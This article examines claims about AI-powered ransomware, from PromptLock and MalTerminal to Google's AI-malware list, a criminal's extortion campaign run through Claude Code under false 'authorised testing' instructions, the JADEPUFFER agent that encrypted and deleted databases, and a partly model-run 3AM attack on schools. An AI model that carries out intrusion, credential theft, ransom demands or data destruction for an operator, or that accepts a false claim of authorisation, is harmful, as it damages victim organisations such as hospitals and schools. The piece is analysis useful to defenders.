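| PromptLock | Yes | July to August 2025 | August 2025 | None |

MalTerminal was probably made before PromptLock, but PromptLock was the first AI-powered ransomware anyone reported. ESET's original wording was therefore accurate on 26 August 2025, when MalTerminal was still unknown. Nobody is known to have used either on a victim.

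Whether "first known" is still right depends on what counts as ransomware. MalTerminal was closer to a ransomware generator, since a person had to pick the attack from a menu, whereas PromptLock contained the instructions for a whole attack and used the model to choose files. ESET could reasonably defend its claim on that ground. Its 2025 press release and its threat report for the first half of 2026 both drop the word "known", which is harder to defend. The threat report calls PromptLock "the first AI-powered ransomware" (ESET, 2026), months after SentinelLABS had published evidence of an older candidate.

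### What Cherepanov said about the threat

Cherepanov's public remarks can look contradictory. In the press release, he said a well-configured model was "enough" to create complex, self-adapting malware, but in the interview ESET published, he played down PromptLock itself. In the same interview, he said it was "almost certain" that cybercriminals would use AI to create new ransomware families. He told The Register that PromptLock could "in theory" be used against organisations but looked like a proof of concept for now, according to an excerpt in Briefly's *Here's how ransomware crims are abusing AI tools*.

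These statements are compatible because they are about different things: what models can do, how dangerous one set of files was, and what criminals would do later. For example, a weak prototype can still demonstrate a dangerous method.

But PromptLock was poor evidence for the press release's claim that a well-configured model was "enough". If that were true, the program built around the model should have been a serious threat, and Cherepanov thought it was not. The tests at New York University also suggest that he overstated what this model could do, and an attacker would still have needed a way into the victim's computer.

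ESET's press release described "the threat it represents" as "very real". ESET probably meant the threat from what somebody else might build with the same method, which is consistent with Cherepanov's interview. But a reader of the release could not tell whether ESET meant that or the samples themselves, and the second reading would contradict the interview.

Cherepanov's prediction was also easier to fulfill than it sounds. He spoke of criminals using AI to create ransomware, which covers any ransomware family that a model helped to write. Anthropic disclosed such a case the same week ESET announced PromptLock, so the prediction had arguably already come true.

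He made a riskier claim when the interviewer asked what the discovery meant for the public, saying that ransomware would probably become more sophisticated, spread faster and be harder to detect, and that attackers could target individuals and small businesses as well as large organisations. Later attacks are a better test of this forecast.

### The sceptics

In its November 2025 report, Google listed five malware families with new AI capabilities, including PromptLock, and announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse". Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, thought the same list showed that attackers were making painfully slow progress three years into the generative AI boom. Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, has also argued that fears of AI-driven hacking are exaggerated.

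Google's descriptions of the five programs support much of Beaumont's case. Google labelled both PromptLock and PROMPTFLUX experimental. PROMPTFLUX was meant to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code to evade antivirus software, but its developer had disabled the function that would have replaced the code, and the program could not yet compromise a victim's device. A third program, FRUITSHELL, was in use, but Google says its prompts are meant to get past AI-based security systems and does not mention the program calling a model to do its work.

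That leaves LameHug and QUIETVAULT, a program that stole developers' credentials and used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more. These two programs show that the technique was in real use, but "a new operational phase" is a grand description of them.

Google responds to such doubts by arguing that experiments give early warning of what attackers will do next. Google Threat Intelligence Group called the new malware "still nascent" and expected to see more of it. This is reasonable, and LameHug is good evidence for it. But Google had said in November that attackers were moving beyond productivity gains, and when the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) updated the findings in February, it opened with just such gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware.

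Criminals also have practical reasons to avoid malware that depends on a model. SentinelLABS called such malware "something of a curiosity", capable and adaptable but also brittle, because a program that relies on a commercial service can stop working if the provider cancels its key. LameHug's developers seem to have anticipated this, since the researchers found 284 different keys across its samples.

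Lukáš Štefanko, a malware researcher at ESET, made a related point in the company's 2026 threat report. A criminal who uses a model to write malware needs the model to comply roughly once, whereas malware that calls a model needs it to comply on every run and may fail when the provider updates the model.

Neither objection applies fully to PromptLock's design, because an attacker who runs a downloaded model has no key for a provider to revoke and decides when to update the model. But the attacker has to provide a machine that can run it, and the model can still refuse, as the larger one often did in the university's tests.

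So far, few criminals seem to have thought this worthwhile. In mid-2026, ESET described generative AI inside malware as "still rare" (ESET, 2026) and thought models' safeguards were probably slowing its adoption. The company's main new example was PromptSpy, an Android program that used Gemini to work out which gestures would keep it running on different phones. ESET's products had detected it only once, in Ukraine in February 2026.

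Meanwhile, ransomware gangs were doing a lot of damage without such methods. ESET cites figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, showing that claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, though only 28% of victims paid. ESET's report on these gangs focuses on more than a hundred tools for disabling security software. Some of those tools contain signs of AI-generated code. This fits Cherepanov's prediction about creating malware, but not the idea that ransomware would soon carry prompts instead of code.

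### Extortion with Claude Code

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from attacks that criminals had a model carry out. An early one was already over when ESET announced PromptLock. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. Anthropic says the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services.

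Claude Code searched for vulnerable systems, helped break into networks, and collected credentials and files. It also analysed victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic put the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in one part of its account, but wrote in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000.

The criminal gave Claude an aim and a file of standing instructions, which set out preferred methods and falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Anthropic says that Claude still made both tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. As Claude's provider, Anthropic could see how the criminal had used it, so it has better evidence of what each of them did than an outside investigator could usually get. It is also the only source for most of the details.

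SecurityWeek concluded that AI-powered ransomware was real, although PromptLock was not an example of it. It was right about the danger, but "AI-powered ransomware" was an imprecise term for this case. The attacker directed a general-purpose agent and did not encrypt the victims' systems, and no ransomware program called a model by itself. Steve Povolny, of the security company Exabeam, gave a better summary when he told SecurityWeek that the attack methods had not changed much but had become easier, faster and cheaper.

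The case also weakens ESET's suggestion that PromptLock marked a potential turning point for cybercriminals, because at least one had already found a simpler way to get a model to do the work.

### JADEPUFFER

In July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first documented case of agentic ransomware, meaning an extortion attack that an AI agent carries out from start to finish. Sysdig named the attacker JADEPUFFER. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent got into one server, moved to a company's production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. It then left a ransom note and deleted whole databases.

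Michael Clark, who leads threat research at Sysdig, had several reasons for thinking a model was in control. The attack code was full of plain-language explanations of its purpose, which people rarely write in commands they will use only once. The attacker also responded to planted text in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. Most convincingly, it diagnosed a failed login and produced a working fix in 31 seconds. A fixed script could run as fast, but it could not have tailored its fixes to a series of different errors, as this attacker did.

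Clark told CyberScoop that a human had still set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, 2026). The agent also had a database password that Sysdig never saw it steal. CyberScoop inferred that a person had obtained the password in an earlier break-in, but Clark's report says only that its origin is unknown. "End-to-end" therefore fairly describes the intrusion Sysdig observed, but not the whole crime.

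The attack also failed as extortion. The agent generated an encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from developers' documentation. Clark could not tell whether the model had reproduced it from its training data or the operator controlled that wallet. The first seems much more likely, because nobody can choose a Bitcoin address to match a published one. The PromptLock samples had a similar defect, since their ransom would apparently have gone to Bitcoin's creator.

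Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, saw these mistakes as signs of an amateur. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), he objects that much of the coverage overlooked the person who directed the model. He is right that the operator matters, especially for deciding who is responsible. But the operator's apparent lack of skill makes the case more worrying in one respect, because someone who did not make sure the key was saved could still destroy a company's data. The criminal had no way to profit, but that did not help the victim.

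JADEPUFFER supports part of what Cherepanov said in 2025. The agent did work that would once have needed a skilled attacker, and it adapted as it went. Unlike PromptLock, which is a self-contained program, it was an agent working through a series of commands. Later in July, the same attacker returned with a purpose-built ransomware program designed to destroy trained AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*. The attacker evidently still needed a dedicated encryption tool, even with a capable agent.

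### The 3AM attack on schools

The security company Bitdefender described a more typical criminal operation in November 2026. An affiliate of 3AM, an established ransomware group, had broken into a UK school's network and used it to reach other schools. Baciu concludes in *3AM Hits European Schools* that a person ran some of the attack and a language model probably ran the rest.

Marius Baciu based this mostly on timing. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole thing. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. But new tasks began only after several minutes, and Baciu thinks a person was probably choosing each task while a model handled the errors. Some commands also contained mistakes typical of a model relying on its training instead of the product's manual.

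Baciu acknowledges that this is weaker evidence than Anthropic had. Bitdefender never saw the attacker's machine, so it could not identify the model or rule out that a person was copying text to and from a chatbot. Copying text that way would still count as using AI in the attack, but the AI would have had much less autonomy than an agent working alone. Bitdefender also limited its claim to be first, calling this the first case of its kind that it had investigated. ESET could have avoided much of the argument over PromptLock by using a similar phrase.

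The attacker relied mainly on tools already built into Windows, and Baciu found nothing novel in the rest of the toolkit. Clark likewise thought none of JADEPUFFER's individual techniques was new or sophisticated. Both attacks are therefore evidence against Cherepanov's forecast that ransomware would become more sophisticated, though they support his expectation that it would become faster.

They give little support to his warning about detection. JADEPUFFER's agent explained its intentions in its own code, which Clark saw as an opportunity for defenders. The 3AM attacker made changes to the schools' networks that Baciu considered rare and easy to monitor. Defenders may still have less time to react to such attacks, even if there are as many signs to detect.
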